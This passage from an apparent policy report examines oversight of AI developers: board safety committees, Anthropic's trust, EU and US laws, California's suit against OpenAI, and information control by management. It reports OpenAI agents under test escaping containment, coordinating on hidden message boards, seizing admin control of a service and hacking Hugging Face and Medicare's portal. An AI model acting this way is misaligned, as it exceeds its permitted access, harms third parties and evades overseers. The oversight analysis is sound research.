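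Paul Christiano had joined the committee earlier in September. The OpenAI Foundation announced that he would sit on its board and attend meetings of the company's board as a non-voting observer. That appears to satisfy another of the October 2025 terms, which required that within a year a director besides Kolter serve on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and model evaluations.

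In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at about 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three years. He described these figures as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. He thought that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and said that joining the board did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's practices. He wrote that the world should judge every developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that the committee's confidential record can't yet meet.

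Christiano's appointment makes the committee better able to argue with engineers. It also makes it a poor test of whether people without technical training can do the job, because the two members who serve only on the nonprofit's board are both machine learning researchers.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has nearly the opposite mix of powers. It chooses most of the company's directors but has no known veto over any release.

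Anthropic intends the trust to be independent of the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, trustees are to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it said that sitting trustees would elect their successors, which should prevent management from picking its own overseers.

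The trustees serve one-year terms, which may weaken them, depending on who decides whether they are reappointed. Outsiders can't check this because the trust's governing agreement was still unpublished in July 2026. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) criticize both the short terms and the unpublished agreement. They recommend fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions, so they are recommending something like their own institution.

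The trust's main power comes from a special class of stock that carries no right to profits. This stock generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, and by July 2026 the trust's appointees held that majority. It can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with directors who would. It would also have to go through the directors to stop a release, which may be too slow if the launch is a week away, although the directors might act sooner if they knew the trustees were prepared to replace them.

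The trust's right to information is less settled. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, the trust received the company's reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. Before a deployment, it also received the deployment decision, with feedback from staff and outsiders. This is much better than a set of slides, because a trustee who reads the feedback can see who disagreed and ask why.

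However, a right based on a company policy lasts only as long as the policy. Anthropic had to consult the trust about changes to the policy, but the board approved them. The company has since issued a third version, which dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if safeguards fell short. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with publicly explaining that change at length. The trust agreement may contain a firmer right to information, but outsiders could not rely on it while it was secret.

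Under the listing documents, the trust keeps its majority of the board, but Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. These include the election of the directors whom the trust does not appoint. A majority of the seven decides how to vote the share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. New investors therefore can't outvote the founders on these matters, even if they all want faster releases.

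The founders may be the bigger problem. Yoshino and Lemos had already noted that shareholders could override the trust in ways that few people understood. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders, whose decisions the trust is supposed to check, can overrule it if they stay united and the employees join them. They need the employees' support, which offers some protection because a workforce that includes many safety researchers might refuse. But Cohen's dialogue requires that nobody doubts who has the final say, and at Anthropic that would depend on a vote that hasn't happened.

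Mowshowitz also expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left. He thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health.

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee too. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is known for work in machine learning, so they are much closer than Kolter or Christiano to the overseer that Cohen's model would have to help. Anthropic has not said publicly that the committee can halt releases, as OpenAI's can.

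### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Only three companies earned any credit for oversight by a board-level risk committee, including two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 90 per cent on that criterion. Anthropic scored 25 per cent because its board received safety reports but had no risk committee at the time.

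| Developer | Board-level risk committee | Oversight body outside the board | Risk governance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 35% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 10% | 12% |
| Meta | 10% or less | 0% | 15% |
| xAI | 10% or less | 0% | 16% |

Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written down, not what their boards did, so a company with an attentive board and a vague document would score badly. Anthropic's 25 per cent is also out of date because the company now has a new committee. The low scores still show that a director who wants to question management at one of these companies can't point to a published rule that entitles him or her to an answer.

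Google DeepMind earned its few points for mentioning "appropriate corporate governance bodies", though it didn't name any. It belongs to Google, so the directors of the parent company, Alphabet, have final authority over its models. They also oversee a search engine and an advertising business.

For years, Meta's shareholders raised child safety at its annual meetings and the company resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on the subject, The Straits Times reports. The shareholders could raise the issue but had no power to stop or remove anyone. Meta's Oversight Board has had more influence. Its rulings on individual posts bind the company, and by the board's own count Meta has adopted about three quarters of its 300-odd recommendations, at least in part. Unlike the advice committee, the board publishes its reasons and can embarrass a company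 that ignores them. But it was set up to judge content, not decisions to release new AI models.

xAI has weakened even its written commitments. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of its framework and found that the company had replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. An independent committee with an approval right could have asked the company to explain these changes.

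### Whether these bodies constrain anyone

The argument that these bodies have real power to hold back models rests mainly on OpenAI. Its safety committee has delayed models, and it doesn't have to prove that anyone broke a rule to do so. The mission-only duty also helps, because a director who holds back a profitable model can tell angry investors that the law did not allow the director to consider their returns. Anthropic's directors can't say this, because a public benefit corporation normally has to balance its stockholders' interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

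A record without refusals doesn't show how much influence a committee has. If management expects the committee to refuse a model, it will fix the model first or never submit it, so the committee's influence is easy to underestimate. But the record would also be empty if management ignored the committee.

The first argument against is that everyone on the nonprofit's board, apart from Kolter and now Christiano, is also a director of the company. The nonprofit's board can remove company directors, but those directors are mostly its own members. A clause also lets it settle disputes over access, but nearly the same people would be on both sides. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". That is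 an odd description of a body with a veto, though the question was about research, so perhaps one shouldn't read too much into the answer.

OpenAI's directors also have commercial ties. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, both run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board decide who qualifies. The nonprofit also has a financial interest, because its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. The tie is closer at Anthropic, where Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board and sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules permit this because the trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from the usual independence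 requirement.

Committee members are also part-time, and there is no public sign that OpenAI's have their own staff. Two busy people can reject a weak safety case that management sends them, but they are unlikely to learn of a test that nobody put on the agenda.

On the public record, OpenAI's committee does constrain releases, but whether it constrains anything before release is unproven. Anthropic's trust could have more power than the committee in a long dispute over who should run the company, but less in a dispute over a single model that must be settled within hours. Both would gain more from better information than from more authority, because neither seems to have come close to using all the authority it has.

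In November 2026, California gave OpenAI's nonprofit board members another reason to scrutinize the company more closely. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous "without proper oversight". A company spokesman said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

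## What regulators and attorneys general can demand

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, just over a year after the state's attorney general gained the right to regular meetings with the company. Meetings and lawsuits are different ways to question a company. In a standing dialogue, officials meet management regularly and keep some access to its records, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In a demand after the event, they use a subpoena or lawsuit to make the company explain an incident they have learned about.

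Cohen's model requires an ongoing dialogue. Churchill asked about the Norfolk landings before any invasion had happened, and he and Brooke had to keep working together whatever the answers were. A subpoena has more legal force than a meeting, but an official has to know that something happened before issuing one, and by then lawyers will be drafting the company's replies. Most legal powers over AI developers suit demands made after the event, though a few also allow regular contact.

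### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office now has these powers:

- Article 91 lets it require the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they are complying.
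- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or if it is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. It can appoint outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- Article 101 lets it fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

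A developer can incur the fine by giving an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request. Suppose the AI Office asked the imaginary company with the network test for every version of its results, and the company sent only the 4 per cent figure. The omission would be an offence even if the model never harmed anyone. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. In Feaver's terms, this is a large penalty for hiding evidence, but the AI Office would still have to find out that a second figure exists.

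The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, within weeks of getting the power to do so. Before demanding information or access, the AI Office can also open a "structured dialogue" with a developer under the Act, which can cover the company's internal tests and safeguards. This resembles the dialogue Cohen describes, but it is optional and has no schedule. It is a step toward a formal demand, and a developer will probably treat it that way.

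The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, provides for more regular contact. Its safety chapter asks signatories to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, to keep both up to date, and to report serious incidents. It also asks them to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, for example to a committee of the board, and to provide the money, staff, computing power and information the job requires. If the AI Office asked a company what staff and information its safety committee had, part-time directors might also get help they had not managed to get themselves.

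The Act generally excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, which is when Cohen's method would be most useful. Signatories to the Code are also expected to assess risks during development, but a developer that kept its best model for internal use could argue that the AI Office had no right to the training records.

### State laws and incident reports

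California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risks from internal deployment. No American state office regularly received information about internal deployment before this, so even a summary is progress. But the law doesn't entitle the office to follow up by questioning the engineers or seeing the test results behind the summary.

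New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeated violations.

| | EU Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's financial regulator |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
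| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. Under SB 53 as enacted, a developer's loss of control over a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI's duty to report the attack under SB 53 probably depended on the deception clause. A company could lose control of its agents dozens of times and still have a reasonable legal argument that it didn't have to report any of them.

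SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises them for breaking their own published rules. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code. According to Not For Private Gain, it is a weaker version of the company's existing Preparedness Framework. The older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in certain fields, and it covers internal deployment. The newer one omits that commitment and mostly covers models deployed outside the company. An official enforcing SB 53 might therefore have to hold OpenAI to the weaker framework.

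OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that Congress build on the state laws SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 to create a federal law, which would override state rules on the same risks. It would go further than SB 53 by having large developers pay for an independent audit every year. Outside assessors would also periodically examine internal deployment and monitoring and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, giving officials a continuing view of what happens before release.

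Under OpenAI's proposal, published on 2 June 2026, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a launch, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would be in much the same position as the imaginary advice committee, though the proposal improves on that arrangement by requiring the developer to publish the findings and how it responded. The proposed duty to report incidents applies to "deployed models", so it might well not have covered an incident that OpenAI disclosed seven weeks after publishing the proposal, in which agents under test had attacked another company.

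### Congress, the FTC and the White House Accord

Congress has not yet decided which of these powers federal officials will have. A comprehensive AI bill was still pending in mid-November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026). Some legislators want to require independent security audits of the most powerful models, Reuters reports in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

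The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can already demand information. On 30 September a senior official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs over the dangers their technology might pose to consumers. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* describes this as the first official US enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Such an investigation demands information after the event, but the FTC Act also lets the agency order companies to file annual or special reports and answer specific questions in writing, without first accusing them of anything. If the FTC sent AI developers the same questions every year, it could compare the answers and ask about the changes, which would be closer to Cohen's practice.

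On 29 September President Trump signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI, with leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a statement of principles under which the companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". The accord also covers outside auditors and board committees.

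Those promises are reasonable. A board committee with an honest auditor might learn more than an official reading summaries. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so an official could ask to see an audit but could not require it. The accord might still have indirect legal force. California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company's public assurances about safety were misleading. A company that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it could face a similar claim, but only if someone discovered that it was not complying.

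### What California obtained from OpenAI in 2025

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, negotiated the right to meet with OpenAI. His office supervises charitable assets in the state, and OpenAI needed him not to object when it restructured in October 2025, so he could ask for things that no AI law gave him. There is no known equivalent for Anthropic, although Bonta said in September 2026 that his office was examining both companies, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

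Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General signed with OpenAI, the company's senior executives must be available to meet him every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must also work with his office on an agenda beforehand and provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".

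This is the clearest standing dialogue that any American official has with an AI developer, and it meets some of Cohen's conditions. Contact is regular, both sides know it will continue, and the attorney general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreement. A lawyer who attended four meetings a year and read up between them could learn a lot about the company.

But the clause doesn't mention the Safety and Security Committee, so Zico Kolter need not attend. It also doesn't give the attorney general access to test records or to the engineers who ran the tests. "Operations and progress" could cover a containment failure or only new products and charitable grants, depending on who writes the agenda.

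The same memorandum is much stricter about corporate transactions. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in who controls the company, for instance, and the notice must include all material facts. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts to review it at the nonprofit's expense. The memorandum has no such provision for a training run or a release. That is understandable in an agreement about a restructuring, but it gives the attorney general stronger rights to information about OpenAI's share structure than about its models.

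### From the meetings to the lawsuit

In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 organisations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) says evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman revealed possible governance failures. The coalition was worried about OpenAI's charitable purpose and the money that belonged to it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

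California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and at the end of the month his office served an investigative subpoena, a legal order to provide information. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into security incidents involving OpenAI and its models. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company looked forward to providing information about the incident and the steps it had taken in response.

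A coalition of 15 states led by Iowa's attorney general also sought information from OpenAI. The trouble began when agents escaped from a test environment, but in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office says it began when OpenAI "released an experimental artificial intelligence model". The error matters because an official who thinks the failure happened at release will ask who approved the release, when the useful question is who approved the test.

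California sued six weeks after it announced the subpoena. Its first claim is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI:

- deliberately left out or removed safeguards when it trained and experimented with its models;
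- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped;
- failed to follow its own internal policies, while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control;
- withheld detailed information about the full range of incidents it knew of.

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been serious, but in others an agent may only have used a tool without permission, so Bonta's phrase doesn't necessarily mean 80 similar attacks. Without a list of the incidents, it is hard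 to judge how much danger anyone was in.

Getting that list is part of the dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the office said OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions".

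OpenAI disputes the overall account. Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to share information. His objection that the suit singles OpenAI out is partly fair, since Anthropic had similar incidents. But it doesn't address the complaint about the subpoenas, and the claim of constructive engagement is hard to reconcile with the state's account of redacted messages. A court could settle this by looking at what OpenAI sent.

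### Whether the meetings brought out any of it

No public evidence shows that the quarterly meetings revealed any of these incidents, or even that all the meetings took place. The complaint's introduction doesn't specify whether the admission about the 80 cases came at a meeting, in reply to a subpoena or in a conversation between lawyers. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, quotes Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". That suggests early contact about the attack, but not advance warning of it.

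Quarterly meetings might have missed the problem even if everyone had been candid. Ten weeks passed between 12 May, when the agents began using an improvised message board, and OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Meetings in early May and early August would have fallen on either side of that period. The memorandum allows extra meetings when needed, but somebody has to know they are needed, and OpenAI's staff did not yet understand what they were seeing.

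The meetings should have been more useful after July, because Bonta's office then knew what kind of failure to ask about and it had a right to timely information about operations. But the right to a meeting did not get the state the detailed account it wanted, and the office resorted to a subpoena within about ten weeks. Perhaps OpenAI refused to answer at the meetings, or perhaps the office wanted answers it could use in court.

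Another difficulty is that the official at the meeting may later sue the company. The 80 cases that OpenAI reported to Bonta's office became a prominent allegation against it, and other developers will have noticed. In Feaver's terms, a lawsuit based on a company's own reports gives companies more to gain from hiding the next incident. Brooke faced no such legal risk when Churchill was rude to him about petrol. American aviation reduces this problem by having NASA, which doesn't discipline pilots, collect their confidential reports of near misses. Bonta's office both receives reports and brings lawsuits, but he could encourage candour by treating incidents that a company reports promptly more leniently than those it conceals.

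The lawsuit's direct penalties are small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once against both. The court could count far more violations, for example one for every customer OpenAI misled, and the state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

The state may gain more from the information and the court order than from the money. If the case goes ahead, both sides can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, as happened with Kolter in the Musk trial. A judgment or settlement could also require continuing access. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook, for instance, required outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. California could ask for similar assessments of OpenAI's testing, along with the right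 to see records and speak to engineers, which it did not get in 2025.

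## How management controls what overseers see

Overseers with a right to see records still depend on management to tell them which records exist. Management also normally writes the board papers and decides when they go out. This is information control, management's power to shape oversight by choosing what overseers see, when, and in what form. It can weaken every legal power described so far, because overseers can't use those powers to examine a test or an incident they have never heard of.

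### Why an overseer might not hear

Take the imaginary company whose model broke into a test network in 4 per cent of attempts, or 18 per cent with better tools. Its safety committee could miss the 18 per cent for any of these reasons:

- Withholding: management has the figure and leaves it out.
- Delay: management sends the figure after the model is already on sale.
- Selective framing: both figures are in the papers, but the summary gives the 4 per cent and an appendix gives the 18 per cent under "non-standard conditions".
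- Narrow scope: management hires an outside reviewer to check the standard test only, and the reviewer truthfully confirms the 4 per cent.
- Confidentiality claims: management says the result is too sensitive to share.
- Failure to know: nobody ran the test with better tools, or an engineer ran it and never told management.

When management doesn't know about a problem, it isn't controlling what overseers see in the ordinary sense, but a committee that hears nothing can't tell whether management is unaware or withholding information. Management may also be partly responsible for its ignorance, since it decides what to monitor. OpenAI has systems that check its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but after the attack on Hugging Face it acknowledged, as Not For Private Gain points out, that these "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

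The penalties in Feaver's model may deter a manager from hiding a result, but a manager who never heard of the result needs better monitoring, or staff who are required to report such results.

Dates often help to distinguish deliberate withholding from an accidental failure to report. Until an employee notices a problem, the company doesn't know about it. If an employee has noticed but the responsible executive hasn't heard, the information was lost inside the company. The overseer's ignorance starts to look like somebody's choice only after that executive knows.

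### OpenAI's board in 2022 and 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who was then one of its directors, said on The TED AI Show podcast in May 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned about the release on Twitter. She must have meant the outside directors, since Sam Altman and two of his colleagues also had seats. Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. OpenAI has said that his ownership was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund.

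The journalist Keach Hagey gave examples of the safety complaint in The Wall Street Journal in 2025. By her account, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. The outside directors found out because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned the test.

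If these accounts are right, they describe different failures. Management may not have told the board about ChatGPT because nobody thought it was a matter for the board, rather than to conceal it. OpenAI called it a research preview, built it on a type of model that developers could already use, and seems not to have expected much from it. A rule that directors be told about every public release would have been enough. The claim about the three approvals was false, whether or not Altman knew it. Toner caught it by asking for the paperwork, which took no technical skill, but the directors heard about India by luck.

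In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. After he returned, the law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, cited these findings in reply to Toner's interview and said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the issues. Altman said he disagreed with her recollection of events.

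The law firm's finding that the directors dismissed Altman over a breakdown of trust doesn't really resolve Toner's claims about what he had and hadn't told them. Trust could have broken down because of the omissions she described or because of a personal falling-out. OpenAI published only a summary, which does not cover the alleged omissions individually.

Sworn evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit makes the directors look less careful. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist and director of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 deposition that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of it with the people concerned. So the directors, who suspected Altman of controlling their information, relied heavily on two other executives for information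 about him.

Zico Kolter testified at the trial in 2026 that nobody pushed back when the safety committee asked for more data. His testimony is more encouraging than Toner's account, but it concerns a later period and a body with firmer powers. Kolter could also only testify about information the committee knew to ask for, so his testimony doesn't show whether management withheld anything else.

### Who knew what before the attack on Hugging Face

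Most of what the public knows about the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. OpenAI therefore chose what to include, although some of it is unflattering to OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who at OpenAI is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving one another notes in a shared software service, which becomes a message board | Nobody |
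| About 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | An internal team, which also sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders, who trace it to a cyber evaluation and the message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the service | Responders, who find that agents have gained administrator control of it |
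| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cyber evaluations | Unknown who approved this |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and get back onto the internet | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in, and OpenAI contacts it as a worried customer | Nobody yet suspects OpenAI's own agents |
| 19–20 July | Another alert starts an investigation | Security staff, who make the connection on 20 July |
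| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | Everyone |

There is no public record of what the safety committee knew at each of these points. On 24 July an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company was reviewing the incident "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). By this account, the committee had a role after the attack, but it is unclear whether it had one before. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed as the incidents came to light.

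One team had seen the message board in May, and the responders to the June alert had seen it too. Yet OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July. If a director had asked those leaders about it on 6 July, they could have given an honest but wrong answer that two groups of their colleagues could have corrected.

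Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws attention to the advice of 27 June. The advice was bad in hindsight, but it may not have looked careless. A cyber evaluation asks agents to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so the staff on call might have taken strange traffic for part of the test. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that agents had taken control of a service they were only supposed to use. Responders blocked the routes they had found and disclosed the flaw to the software's maker, and the evaluations were running again within two days of the shutdown. Somebody outside management might have wanted to question that decision, but there is no public sign that anybody got the chance.

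OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). No public evidence shows that executives hid the message board from the committee. So far, the better explanation is that the company failed to learn what some of its employees knew. The amount of data probably made this more likely. In a letter to Altman, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) quoted press reports that OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data.

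OpenAI's framing of the incident also had an effect, even if nobody intended it, because it suggested who should deal with the problem. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company initially understood the incident "primarily as a security issue" and later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. A security team would close any hole it found, while a team worried about misalignment would ask why the agents were looking for holes and whether they would look for others. On 5 July OpenAI closed the holes it had found, and three days later the agents had found others.

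The later investigations were narrow. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the evaluations resumed, so it leaves out the sighting in May and the advice of 27 June. OpenAI's own report covers those dates but concentrates on technical lessons, and the company said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The limits may have an innocent reason, since the two groups are experts on how models behave and had about a month. But a reader of their analysis would learn much more about the agents' decisions than about the managers'.

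### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, nine days before the alert that staff decided not to act on, another OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

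- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, which it found in a review of old training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff found it in a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
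- On 19 September, the prime minister's office heard about it.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken far too long, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the days from the breach to the email. OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach for up to eight weeks, which was a failure of monitoring. It then knew for at least four weeks without telling the Australians. A reporting deadline could have cut the second delay to a few days but would not have shortened the first. The Australian government was responsible for the nine-day delay after the email.

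The way OpenAI reported the incident also slowed the agency's response. Its email was about a "security vulnerability", though it explained that an OpenAI model had found a way to run commands on the server, and it offered a briefing and evidence. But the email went to an inbox that received many hoaxes, and the agency initially rated the incident low-impact. A phone call to the agency's head of information security would have been hard to overlook.

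On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour by its models, along with six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. The framework puts cases that affect another organisation on a slower track for security reasons, and this one might have belonged there. That could justify keeping the breach from the public for a while, but not from the portal's owner, who needed to know about it to fix it.

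Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He said OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and would support laws requiring such reports. The lesson is sensible, and a company could apply it to its own directors as well as to foreign governments.

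### When silence is evidence

How worried should an overseer be when no news arrives? It depends on whether the overseer knows that management has any news to give.

Suppose a company carries out 100 training runs and 20 of them are unsafe. It checks a random half of the runs with a test that is always accurate. Management reports only the good results.

Of the 50 tested runs, 40 pass and 10 fail, and the overseer hears only about the 40 that pass. The other 60 runs are the 10 that failed and the 50 that nobody tested, 10 of which are also unsafe. So 20 of the 60 unreported runs are unsafe, or 33 per cent, compared with 20 per cent of all runs. Not hearing about a run is therefore mild evidence that it is unsafe, but most unreported runs are safe.

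In general, if a share *p* of runs is unsafe and the company tests a share *t*, then

chance that a silent run is unsafe = *p* / (1 − *t*(1 − *p*)).

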